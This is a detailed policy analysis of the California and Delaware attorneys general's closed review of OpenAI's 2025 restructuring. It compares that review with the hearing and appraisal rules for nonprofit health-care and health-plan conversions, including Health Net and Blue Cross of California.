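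They rejected the petitioners' remedies because OpenAI no longer planned the restructuring the petitioners wanted to stop. The nonprofit would keep control, so in their view nobody needed to value its assets as if control were changing hands. They called Musk's $97.4 billion bid a sham. They also dismissed the comparison with health-plan conversions, partly because the California statute behind those cases covers health facilities. As Obsolete pointed out, the petition had described OpenAI's plan accurately when the coalition filed it. OpenAI did not object to valuations in general. Altman had told employees on May 5 that "independent financial advisors" would support the size of the nonprofit's stake.

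The lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Not For Private Gain, which had made similar arguments, replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Aguilar complained that OpenAI was implying that his coalition worked with Musk. OpenAI was then also emailing the coalition's members to offer a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals".

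Once the letter was public, people with inside knowledge could check its claims. The lawyers had written that there was no reason to question the motives of the employees who backed Altman in November 2023. A former employee who had signed the staff's letter of support told Obsolete that this was false. The company had been arranging for employees to sell shares at the time, and people had "millions of dollars on the line". Bonta's staff may have known this already, but the closed process did not guarantee that they would.

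Some of the best evidence in favor of private talks is in a footnote in the letter. OpenAI's lawyers declined there to argue about the limits of Bonta's authority, or about whether California or Delaware law applied, because of the "current posture of productive cooperation" with both states. In a lawsuit they would almost certainly have raised both points, and California might have spent months defending its powers before a judge considered the charity's assets. Bonta put off that dispute by negotiating, but he could have cooperated with OpenAI and still published both sides' arguments.

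### Offers, documents and terms

A company may offer more in private because it can take an offer back. Suppose OpenAI was willing to let a committee halt the release of its models, but only if the states accepted the end of the profit caps. Its lawyers could suggest this trade in a closed meeting and withdraw it if the states refused. If they had made the offer publicly, Musk's lawyers might have presented it as an admission that the existing safeguards were weak, and critics might have treated it as the starting point for their next demand. American courts generally bar parties from using a settlement offer to prove liability, partly to encourage such offers, but the rule doesn't bind investors or reporters. Private talks also let officials explore a compromise before their allies can condemn it.

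A critic can accept all this and still want to see the reasons for the final deal. An appraisal of the nonprofit's rights is not an offer, and a hearing on finished terms would not reveal earlier drafts. But if OpenAI's negotiators expected the states to make new demands after such a hearing, they might hold back a concession to offer then.

Confidentiality can also help states obtain documents. To judge the deal, they needed material such as financial projections and investor contracts, which Meta and Musk's AI company, xAI, would have liked to read. Both attorneys general had the legal power to demand documents, but a company that fears publication can dispute each demand and hand over the minimum. The law professor Arthur Miller likewise argued in *Confidentiality, Protective Orders, and Public Access to the Courts* (1991) that confidentiality in civil lawsuits led parties to exchange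 information more freely and made settlement easier.

Both sides in a lawsuit can usually see the confidential documents, but the people with most at stake in a charity review are not parties to it and have no access to them. Officials can reduce this conflict between confidentiality and public access by withholding trade secrets and publishing the rest. Outsiders also can't tell whether confidentiality had the promised effect here, because they don't know what OpenAI handed over or whether it resisted any requests.

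The argument that negotiation secured better terms is stronger. A judge who found that OpenAI's directors had breached their duties could have blocked the transaction or ordered a financial accounting. The judge would have been much less likely to order quarterly meetings between executives and state officials, or to require OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. OpenAI agreed to both in the settlement, which also spared the states the risk of losing in court and getting nothing.

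The headquarters promise also shows how a negotiator's interests can differ from the charity's. The promise brings California jobs and tax revenue, but its benefit to the rest of humanity is less obvious. Before the deal, OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state if regulators obstructed the restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Obsolete reported that Altman wrote on October 28 that he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. People outside the talks can't tell whether Bonta gave up anything to get the promise in writing.

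The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reports that the decision came "after a heavy lobbying campaign". Private talks can hide pressure on officials as well as offers from a company.

*Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), by the legal scholar Margaret Lemos, compares the suits that attorneys general bring for their citizens with class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. In both, the representative may settle for reasons that the people represented don't share. A class-action settlement requires notice to the class and a judge's approval, but an attorney general can often settle without either. Bonta and Jennings did not sue, so no judge reviewed their bargain. Lemos's concern is a reason to let someone outside the negotiation examine the terms before they take effect, not a reason to avoid settling.

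### The financing deadline

OpenAI had a financial reason to restructure quickly. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed its recapitalization by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, so $20 billion depended on the deadline. Ticong (2025), in *‘Catastrophic’ Stakes*, put the amount at $19 billion.

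A defender can argue that delay would have hurt the charity itself. OpenAI needed money for computing power, and if it fell behind its rivals, the nonprofit's stake would lose value and its control would matter less. In the May 15 letter, OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise depended on changing that structure soon.

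Critics doubted that OpenAI needed the change. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested did little to limit fundraising. Obsolete also contrasted OpenAI's account with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than the company sought in its October 2024 round. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may have refused to invest while others competed to do so.

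Even if OpenAI did need the money, the dates don't show that it needed a closed process. OpenAI accepted SoftBank's deadline when both state reviews were already under way. If officials let such a deadline determine their procedure, other companies could avoid a hearing by setting deadlines of their own.

The states also had some time to spare. The recapitalization closed on October 28, nine weeks before the year-end deadline, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Bonta and Jennings could have published the proposed terms in late October, heard from the public in November and decided in early December. The schedule would have been tight, and a serious objection might have pushed the deal past the deadline. But the prospect of losing $20 billion put pressure mainly on OpenAI, so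 a slower process might have strengthened the states' position.

### Rivals in the room

OpenAI also had reason to fear obstruction. At a hearing, Musk and Meta could have sent experts, filled the record with objections and gone to court over any that the officials failed to answer. OpenAI was still complaining about Musk in April 2026, after the deal, when it asked both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

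Yet the closed process did not keep the rivals away. Meta wrote to Bonta, and Musk took his case to trial, where jurors concluded in May 2026 that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer called the states' agreement a "hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Jennings and Bonta could have answered that charge more easily if they had published findings.

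The risk of obstruction is a good reason for firm rules at a hearing, but a weaker reason for not holding one. An official who runs a hearing can limit speaking time and ask witnesses who pays them. Bonta's office had already shown that it could recognize self-interest when it refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. Rivals can also be useful witnesses, because they understand the business and can afford valuation experts.

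### What caused the reversal in May

If private pressure from the attorneys general made OpenAI abandon its first plan, that would be strong evidence for defenders of confidential negotiation. Delaware's account credits the two offices, and both were involved early. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) describes a letter that Jennings sent OpenAI's lawyers six months before the coalition filed its petition, asking for more information about the plan. By November 2024 OpenAI was also in talks with Bonta's office, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CalMatters. But OpenAI still published its first plan in December, so the officials had not yet persuaded it to leave the nonprofit in control.

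Outside pressure grew over the next four months. Musk made his bid in February, and in April the coalition filed its petition and former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain published its open letter later that month. ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025) places the reversal directly after the open letter. This sequence suggests that outside pressure may have contributed to the reversal, but the talks with the states continued through the same months, so it's impossible to separate the effects of the pressure and the talks from the dates alone.

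In its May 5 announcement, OpenAI (2025) credited both, saying it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. All of these accounts come from interested parties. Jennings had reason to claim a success for her office, and OpenAI still needed the officials' consent and wanted the civic leaders' goodwill.

A third possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted part of what it conceded. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit's board as a defense against Musk's bid. Not For Private Gain later noted that the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors could serve that purpose.

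OpenAI's investors lost little from the concession. Altman said the compromise satisfied them enough to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said SoftBank's $40 billion was still on track, Fortune (2025) reported, and SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed".

Critics disagreed about how much the nonprofit had gained. The introduction to *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, calls the concession "in itself largely meaningless". In *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, saw something to celebrate but wanted details of how the nonprofit would exercise control.

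The terms that the states added between May and October are better evidence for negotiation, because OpenAI's May 15 letter shows what the company had already offered. It had offered the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them, a veto over any sale or change of mission, and access to the company's technology and staff. OpenAI made these promises before the summer's talks, though the talks may have made them firmer.

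OpenAI made large concessions on other points. In May its lawyers expected the PBC's directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Delaware law requires by default. By October the directors had to consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security, and the committee that could halt a release had to remain part of the nonprofit. The May letter contains neither commitment, and no court ordered either one.

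Public argument probably also contributed to these terms. Three days before OpenAI's letter, Not For Private Gain had suggested that the new company's certificate of incorporation should put the mission above profit. The final certificate does this in part. The attorneys general used publicity themselves. They sent their September warning about ChatGPT after meeting with OpenAI's legal team, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, and the press soon reported it.

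Most plausibly, outsiders supplied many of the objections and at least one of the remedies, and the attorneys general could make OpenAI take them seriously because they could sue. Letters alone would probably not have won the safety terms. But the attorneys general would still have had the power to sue if they had published a draft of the agreement and asked for comments before signing it.

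## Whether the law required a hearing or an appraisal

California and Delaware both have statutes on how the state must review nonprofit conversions in health care. OpenAI runs no hospitals or health plans, so these statutes did not require Bonta or Jennings to hold a public hearing. Neither official had a clear duty to commission an independent appraisal, and neither would have had one even for a hospital's conversion.

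### California's rules for hospitals and health plans

Under sections 5914 to 5926 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility needs the attorney general's "written consent" before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control over them, to a for-profit company. Before deciding, the attorney general "shall conduct one or more public meetings", including one in the county where the facility is. He must announce the meeting in local newspapers at least 14 days ahead, in the main languages spoken at the facility.

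The attorney general has 90 days from the nonprofit's notice to consent, refuse, or consent with conditions. He can take another 45 days in some cases, for example if the parties substantially change the deal after the first public meeting. He may then hold another meeting about the change. The legislature evidently expected some companies to offer new terms after a hearing, which suggests that a hearing need not end the bargaining.

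The statute lists ten factors for the attorney general to consider. They include whether the terms are "fair and reasonable" to the nonprofit, whether private individuals gain improperly, and whether the parties manipulated the market value downward. He must also consider whether the price is fair market value, which the statute defines as "the most likely price" in a competitive and open market where both sides are well informed and have enough time.

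The statute does not require an independent appraisal. It lets the attorney general hire experts "in his or her sole discretion" and makes the nonprofit pay for them. The current text leaves the method of valuation to the attorney general, although the critics' coalition, in its January 2025 letter, described the 1996 law as requiring an independent assessment of market value. The attorney general must give his decision in writing, but he need not make findings, explain how he weighed the ten factors, or publish an expert's figure. He must let anyone read the nonprofit's notice and the other material in the public file.

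Section 999.5 of the California Code of Regulations limits the consent requirement to facilities in California and keeps nonprofits from avoiding review by splitting one deal into several.

Health plans have separate rules under a different official. The California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1399.74* (2022) requires the director who regulates the plans to publish a newspaper notice when a nonprofit plan applies "to restructure or convert". The process includes a public hearing even for small plans, and the California Department of Managed Health Care held one for a plan with about 4,700 members.

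OpenAI's lawyers correctly told Bonta in May 2025 that section 5914 was "inapplicable here". They also gave a second, weaker reason for setting the health cases aside, that the recapitalization was not "a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". The health-plan rules cover restructurings as well as conversions, and the hospital rules cover any "exchange" of a material amount of assets with a for-profit company. In the same letter, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" for shares in the PBC. A hospital charity that did this would probably have needed consent, so OpenAI was exempt more because of its line of business than because of the form of its deal.

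The lawyers also wrote that the state's actions in the 1990s had relied on section 5914. The legislature added that section in 1996, partly in response to earlier conversions, so the state cannot have relied on it in those cases.

### The general rules for charities

Under section 5913 of the California Corporations Code, most other charities must give the attorney general written notice 20 days before they dispose of "all or substantially all" of their assets, but they do not need the attorney general's consent. The attorney general can waive the notice. The section does not provide for a public meeting or a check of the price.

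The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines "substantially all" as at least 75% of the charity's assets, by either book or market value, and treats related transactions as one. The notice must contain all material facts, including any opposition the charity knows of or expects. If someone affiliated with the charity might benefit financially, the charity must also describe the price, the estimated fair market value of what is transferred, and the alternatives its board considered. This estimate, which the charity itself provides, is the closest the general rules come to requiring an appraisal.

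OpenAI's transaction seems to fit section 5913, since its lawyers said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly the equity stakes it exchanged. But OpenAI closed the deal 18 days after its first formal notice, two days short of the section's notice period. Either Bonta waived the remaining days, or the parties thought that section 5913 did not apply or that OpenAI had already satisfied it. The California memorandum does not cite the section or mention a waiver. The two days probably made little difference because the review was so long.

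The same regulations put notices, requests for approval and the attorney general's responses in a charity's public file. A charity can ask the attorney general to keep out trade secrets and personal documents. If OpenAI gave its October notices under these rules, the public should by default be able to read at least part of them. Paragraph 20 of the California memorandum applies the notice regulations to future changes, such as a sale of control over the PBC, so there is a good argument that notices of those changes belong in the file too.

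The Supervision Act, the broader law that Bonta cited in the memorandum, lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. He can order people to give information under oath and produce their records. But the provisions cited in the memorandum and the critics' petition do not require him to hold a hearing, obtain an appraisal or decide by a certain date.

### A Delaware charity in California

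The Supervision Act clearly covers out-of-state charities like OpenAI's nonprofit, which registered as a charity with the attorney general in 2017, according to the San Francisco Foundation's petition.

It is less clear whether section 5913 covers out-of-state charities. The section refers only to "a corporation". Section 5914, the hospital rule, covers corporations that meet the code's definition and adds "any foreign nonprofit corporation" that runs a health facility. The addition would be unnecessary if the definition included corporations from other states.

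The petitioners argued that section 5913 did apply to OpenAI, and that it should have reported the transfer of its staff, technology and computing resources to the for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI replied that it had reported the change to the attorney general's office, citing an annual registration form dated November 30, 2020, more than 20 months after it publicly announced the new arm. If section 5913 applied, a form filed that late could not have met the requirement for advance notice.

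Courts also follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governed matters like bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California law governed the charitable assets because OpenAI had built up and used them in California. They relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appellate decision that limits the doctrine when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

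OpenAI's lawyers declined to answer this argument while cooperating with both states. The memorandum doesn't settle it either, since it cites California's supervisory powers but applies Delaware law to the directors' duties. A court might have had to decide the question if Bonta had ordered OpenAI to take part in a hearing and OpenAI had refused.

### Delaware's health care law

The Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* subchapter covers hospitals, nursing homes, health insurers and related nonprofits. Such a nonprofit must notify the attorney general at least 180 days before a conversion closes. The attorney general makes the first determination of how much of the nonprofit's fair market value belongs to the public. That figure is "subject to the approval of the Court of Chancery", the state court that hears most disputes about corporations and trusts.

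The act does not require a public hearing or an outside appraiser. A judge's approval serves some of the same purposes, because someone outside the negotiation has to accept the value. Court proceedings are also usually public, although a judge can seal sensitive documents.

Delaware's law is strictest about who receives the money. It must go to a new charity whose board is appointed by the governor and confirmed by the state senate, from names nominated by a community committee. Nobody who was a director, officer or manager of the converting nonprofit may serve in those roles at the new charity. The charity must also remain independent of the for-profit company and publish an annual report. The petitioners had asked California for a similar separation. The OpenAI Foundation could not have met Delaware's standard, because it is the converting nonprofit under a new name.

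For other charities, Delaware's attorney general relies on common law, the rules courts developed through their decisions. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. The health care act leaves the attorney general's common-law powers intact. When the Delaware Department of Justice announced Jennings's decision, it cited no statute that set out steps for her review.

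The rare interventions that the attorney general's spokesman described to The Philadelphia Inquirer usually concern hospitals. Hospital cases have their own statute, which did not cover OpenAI's restructuring.

The next table compares the main duties with what happened in OpenAI's case.

| Duty | California hospitals | California charities in general | Delaware health care nonprofits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
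| Notice to the attorney general | Before the nonprofit agrees to the deal | 20 days before it disposes of substantially all assets | 180 days before closing | Formal notice to California 18 and 15 days before closing |
| Consent | Attorney general's written consent | None | None, but a court must approve the public's share of the value | None; both states agreed not to object |
| Public hearing | At least one public meeting | None | None | None known |
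| Appraisal | Attorney general must consider fair market value; experts optional | Charity's own estimate, if an insider may benefit | Attorney general determines the value; no outside appraiser required | No published appraisal; Moelis analyzed the deal for Delaware |
| Findings | Written decision, but no duty to explain it | None | None | None published |
| Deadline for the state | 90 days, with a possible 45 more | None | None | None; both reviews lasted more than a year |

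Critics who want a hearing can therefore point to a California law that requires one for hospitals. None of these three sets of rules requires the published independent appraisal and detailed findings that some critics want.

### Consent and non-objection

A California hospital cannot complete its deal without the attorney general's consent, so if he is unconvinced, he can stop it by refusing to sign. OpenAI did not need consent, so to stop the recapitalization, Bonta or Jennings would have had to sue, persuade a judge that it was unlawful, and probably obtain an injunction before the closing date.

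The two attorneys general won the concessions without a veto, which in one way makes the concessions look more impressive, although SoftBank's deadline gave OpenAI a reason to settle. But an official who has to prove a case may accept terms that he would reject if he could simply withhold consent, so a consent requirement might have helped the charity more than a hearing would have.

A formal approval can also protect the parties afterwards. In California, for example, self-dealing is a transaction in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. If the attorney general approves the transaction, a court can no longer grant remedies for the self-dealing. His silence gives no such protection, and he may also decline to comment. The OpenAI memorandum contains no approval of this kind.

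The closest match for what Bonta did may be a procedure for charities that want to amend their articles of incorporation. A charity can ask the attorney general to rule on whether he "will or may oppose" the change, so that it knows whether to expect a lawsuit from the state. Bonta gave OpenAI similar assurance about a whole transaction, but only on certain conditions.

The two forms also differ in how the state enforces its conditions. If a hospital breaks a condition of the attorney general's consent, the statute entitles him to a court order enforcing the condition and to repayment of his legal fees. With OpenAI, he would have to enforce the memorandum as an agreement in the San Francisco court it names, and the memorandum does not provide for repayment of his legal fees.

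OpenAI has nevertheless used the two officials' decision much as it would use an approval. It argued that Musk's challenge to the transition was an attempt to take over the officials' regulatory authority, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*.

### Whether they could have held a hearing anyway

Nothing in these statutes prevented Bonta from holding a public meeting. The Supervision Act adds to his existing powers without replacing them. He might have needed a court's help to compel witnesses to attend, but he did not need OpenAI's permission to listen to economists, former employees or the petitioners. Jennings also had broad common-law powers, and no rule barred her from holding a hearing, but she had less of a model to follow because even her state's health care law does not require one.

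California's legislature required hearings for health care and chose not to require them elsewhere, but it did not forbid them. A defender of the two officials could argue that an attorney general who adds steps for one company is writing his own law, and that the company can fairly complain of being singled out. This is a reasonable argument against imposing new burdens on a charity without warning, but a meeting for public comment would have burdened OpenAI very little.

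Bonta's office probably borrowed from the hospital statute in one place. Paragraph 20 of the memorandum, on hiring experts for later reviews, uses phrases such as "all actual, reasonable, direct costs" that also appear in section 5919. The memorandum does not include the hospital rules' requirement for public meetings or their definition of fair market value.

The test of fairness also differs slightly. Under the hospital statute, the test is whether a deal is "fair and reasonable" to the nonprofit, while paragraph 22 uses "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Read literally, paragraph 22 could be satisfied by a deal that was only fair or only reasonable. The "or" may be loose drafting, and the difference would matter only if the parties litigated the clause.

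The timetable would have depended on which rules the officials copied. Under California's 14-day minimum, Bonta could have announced a meeting on October 13, when OpenAI completed its notice, and held it on October 27, but that was the date of the memorandum, so he would have had almost no time to consider what he heard. If he had taken the full 90 days, the decision could have come as late as January 11, 2026, after SoftBank's year-end deadline. Delaware's 180-day rule would have been much harder to reconcile with the financing, because if OpenAI had first given notice on October 10, it could not have closed until April 2026. Both periods could have started earlier, though, because OpenAI had announced the main features of the plan in May.

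### Why the rules cover health care

Large conversions have long happened mainly in health care, and states have responded with rules. The Urban Institute's *Requires Notice or Oversight* counts 32 states that require notice or oversight when hospitals convert. Legislators can also easily see the risks when a hospital changes hands. A new owner might close the emergency room, and people nearby may have nowhere else to go.

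The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2026) gives reasons of this kind. Its preamble calls hospitals essential public resources and links staff cuts and closures to takeovers by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to resell them. It also warns that investors can gain influence over a nonprofit gradually, without a full conversion, through minority stakes and rights to appoint directors.

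These reasons explain the local features of hospital law better than its financial features. A meeting in the county where a hospital operates makes sense because its patients live nearby, whereas OpenAI's beneficiaries are supposed to be all of humanity. But only two of the ten factors in California's hospital statute concern local services, one for health care and one for cultural interests. The other eight include fair market value, private gain and breach of trust, and an official could ask about any of them when reviewing OpenAI. In explaining its proposed hospital regulations, the California Attorney General's office presented its oversight of hospitals as part of its general duty to protect charitable assets.

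Less than a year after the OpenAI decision, Delaware tightened its conversion law, but only for hospitals. Senate Bill 313, much of which is now in the Delaware Code, bars for-profit buyers from taking control of nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028, unless the deal closed before July 20, 2026. It also permanently extends the conversion rules to deals made through affiliates and to sales or leases of a hospital's main buildings.

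*A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* (2020), from the consumer group Consumer Reports, is a broader draft law for legislators, covering any corporation formed or operating for charitable or public benefit purposes. If the assets to be converted are worth $5 million or more at "full, fair market value", the nonprofit must get the attorney general's approval before completing the transaction. Under a law like this, how closely the state had to review a conversion would depend on the value of the assets, and OpenAI would not have been exempt because it was outside health care.

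## Public hearings and appraisals in health-plan conversions

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring modeled their demands on earlier conversions of nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies. In September 2024 Public Citizen told Bonta that Blue Cross of California was perhaps "the key precedent", because the state had made the insurer give more than $3 billion to charity. In several of these conversions, charities received far more than the company first offered. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from hearings and appraisals rather than from bargaining, rival bids and rising share prices.

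### The California conversions of the 1980s

Many early conversions involved health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through particular doctors and hospitals for a fixed fee. California's Department of Corporations regulated HMOs and had to approve their conversions. A converting HMO owed charity a sum equal to its current value, so the department largely decided how much the public received.

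Judith Bell, now one of OpenAI's critics at the San Francisco Foundation, worked on health-plan conversions at Consumers Union (now Consumer Reports). In a 1996 American Prospect article, she compared the values regulators had accepted with what the new companies were soon worth. Two of her examples are from California and two from elsewhere.

| HMO | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
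|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare, California | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million, within a year | 125 times |
| Family Health Plan (FHP), California | $38 million (1985) | $135 million, two years after approval | 3.5 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | 200 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | 10 times |

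Bell was an advocate choosing examples, and a later market value can include new investment and growth that the old nonprofit had not earned. Such gains might explain part of FHP's increase, although the company's value would have had to almost double every year, but they can hardly explain PacifiCare's. Bell blamed the valuation methods. Some regulators had counted only tangible property and left out the HMO's name, its subscribers and its contracts with doctors, which were often worth more. Most had not looked at competing bids or stock prices.

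Consumers Union criticized the price of FHP's conversion, and the state attorney general challenged it in court, but the conversion went through anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Neither the public objections nor the lawsuit helped the charity when the agency that had to approve the deal was satisfied with the price.

### Health Net

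Health Net, California's second-largest HMO, tried to convert in much the same way. Its executives negotiated quietly with the Department of Corporations and filed a plan in March 1991 without announcing it. The public could read the filing, but the press only began reporting the details about two months later.

Under the plan, 32 managers would take control of the company, and a new charity would receive $108 million. Health Net would pay $15 million at once and the rest over 15 years from the cash the business generated. The accounting firm Ernst & Young calculated the $108 million under the department's guidelines, and Health Net's chairman, Roger Greaves, called the figure independent. But Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the price was about two and a half times one year's profit. Greaves could point to losses of $60 million in 1987 and 1988 as a reason for caution.

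Harry Snyder of Consumers Union said the price was at least tens of millions of dollars too low. The department put off its decision and began re-examining the valuation. Greaves said officials had told him that complaints had created "considerable political pressure". The department's chief deputy commissioner disputed that description but said he had questions of his own. Greaves also said he regretted not announcing the plan, because the criticism had all come in one week.

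The department then rejected the valuation, and four competitors, including Humana and Blue Cross of California, made bids. Health Net turned them all down but had to raise its own offer to $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's shares. In 1992 the cash and shares went to the California Wellness Foundation, a conversion foundation (a separate charity endowed with the value of a converted nonprofit).

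By 1996 the foundation's assets were worth $800 million to $900 million. Bell concluded that Californians had received eight or nine times the original offer. She compared a 1996 value with a 1991 price, so her figure includes several years of growth. The cash alone was nearly three times the first offer, which is a safer measure of what the regulator achieved at the time by resisting.

The shares turned out to matter more than the cash. Health Net's executives had bought the other 20% of the company for $1.5 million, and at that price the foundation's 80% would have cost $6 million. By April 1996 the executives' shares were worth about $315 million. If the department had settled for a fixed sum, even a generous one, the charity would have missed nearly all of the increase in value. Defenders of the OpenAI deal can also cite this case, since OpenAI's nonprofit took shares.

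Bell credits the higher price to the department's rejection of the first valuation and to the bidding, and does not mention a public hearing. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, Jack Ehnes, a former Colorado insurance commissioner, believed that bidding probably gives a better idea of a company's value than hearings or a theoretical audit. But rivals can bid only if they know a company is for sale and have time to act. At Health Net, publicity and the department's delay probably gave them both.

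Two staff members of the California Wellness Foundation later wrote for Grantmakers In Health that the transaction drew "unprecedented attention from advocates, government regulators, and state legislators". The next big conversion received much closer scrutiny from the start.

### Blue Cross of California

In August 1992 Blue Cross of California asked the Department of Corporations to approve a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, Blue Cross planned to put its most profitable operations into WellPoint and sell some of the stock to the public. It called this a "restructuring" and argued that it owed charity nothing, because the law applied only when an entire nonprofit became a business, and the nonprofit would continue to exist and hold most of the stock.

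Consumers Union opposed the plan. Nettie Hoge, who worked there, raised concerns in the Los Angeles Times (1992) about Blue Cross's charitable obligations. The department approved the plan that December without requiring any payment to charity. WellPoint took over about 90% of the nonprofit's assets, and investors bought 20% of WellPoint's stock in 1993.

Phil Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's judiciary committee, then persuaded Blue Cross to give at least $5 million a year to charity for 20 years. This is probably the $100 million offer that appears in later accounts. At an assumed discount rate of 8%, the payments would have been worth only about $49 million at the start.

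Gary Mendoza, a new corporations commissioner, reopened the matter in August 1993. He asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable obligations, and by May 1994 he had made clear that its answers were inadequate. Consumer groups, later joined by doctors, nurses and unions, supported him with letters, petitions and legal analyses. In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to put all of the nonprofit's assets into a new foundation.

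Blue Cross made this financial concession but proposed weak controls on the foundation. It wanted to register the foundation under a section of the tax code that political advocacy groups often use, and to keep its own directors in charge. The foundation could have contributed to election campaigns or paid for research that helped WellPoint.

Mendoza held a public meeting on the proposal on December 9, 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994) reports that most of the groups there supported it, and that several speakers urged him to approve it quickly so that grants could begin. One of those speakers ran a children's hospital that had received $1 million from Blue Cross the year before. Some critics asked for safeguards to keep the money from flowing back to WellPoint, and for more members of minority groups on the board. Mendoza said "our most important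 priority is getting it right" and would not say when he would decide.

The department eventually approved two foundations. The larger, now the California Endowment, had a majority of new and independent directors, found with the help of three search firms. The smaller, the California HealthCare Foundation, had a majority of former Blue Cross directors, but its charter banned political activity and imposed strict rules on conflicts of interest. Mendoza could not remove the old directors altogether because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association wanted them to stay in charge and could take away the company's right to use the Blue Cross name.

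The department hired independent consultants to advise on the company's value and the foundations' structure, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The next table shows which steps were public and which were closed.

| Date | Step | Public or closed | Required by law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 1992 | Department approves the move to WellPoint | Agency review, with objections from consumer groups | Approval was required |
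| About 1993 | Isenberg obtains $5 million a year | Closed bargaining | No |
| August 1993 to September 1994 | Mendoza rejects Blue Cross's answers, and it offers all the nonprofit's assets | Closed talks during a public campaign | Charity was owed the value of converted assets, but Blue Cross denied that the rule applied |
| December 9, 1994 | Mendoza hears comments on the foundation | Public meeting | Apparently not |
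| 1995 | Department approves two foundations | Closed bargaining, with outside consultants | Approval was required; consultants apparently were not |
| 1996 | WellPoint and Blue Cross agree on final terms | Public announcement and shareholder vote | Department's approval was required |

Blue Cross had therefore agreed before the public meeting to give up all of the nonprofit's assets, so the meeting cannot explain the increase from $100 million to more than $2 billion. The meeting may have influenced the final terms on the foundations' boards and conflict rules, which answered some of the critics' objections. But Consumers Union and others were making the same objections elsewhere, so the meeting's effect is uncertain.

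Governing also doesn't give Mendoza's negotiating skill most of the credit. It says that Blue Cross's executives had made political mistakes by insulting an important legislator and annoying the governor, and that the law was on Mendoza's side. Mendoza's power to insist and the public campaign probably reinforced each other, much as official power and public pressure seem to have done when OpenAI dropped its first plan.

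The rest of the increase came largely from the stock market. The charities were to receive the nonprofit's 80% stake in WellPoint, so their endowment rose with the share price. WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, later said that charity had benefited from "our good performance". Once Blue Cross agreed to hand over all its shares, the exact appraisal mattered less, because WellPoint's stock had a public price.

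The collapse of WellPoint's planned merger with Health Net's parent company put the foundations' future in doubt, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Giants' Deal Off*. The department had approved $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares for the foundations as part of that merger. In February 1996, WellPoint and Blue Cross agreed on a new plan that they, too, called a recapitalization. It would pay $10 in cash for each WellPoint share, or $800 million on the 80 million shares that Blue Cross held. By then, regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole stake to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996), so the obligation survived the failed merger. The two foundations eventually received about $3.2 billion.

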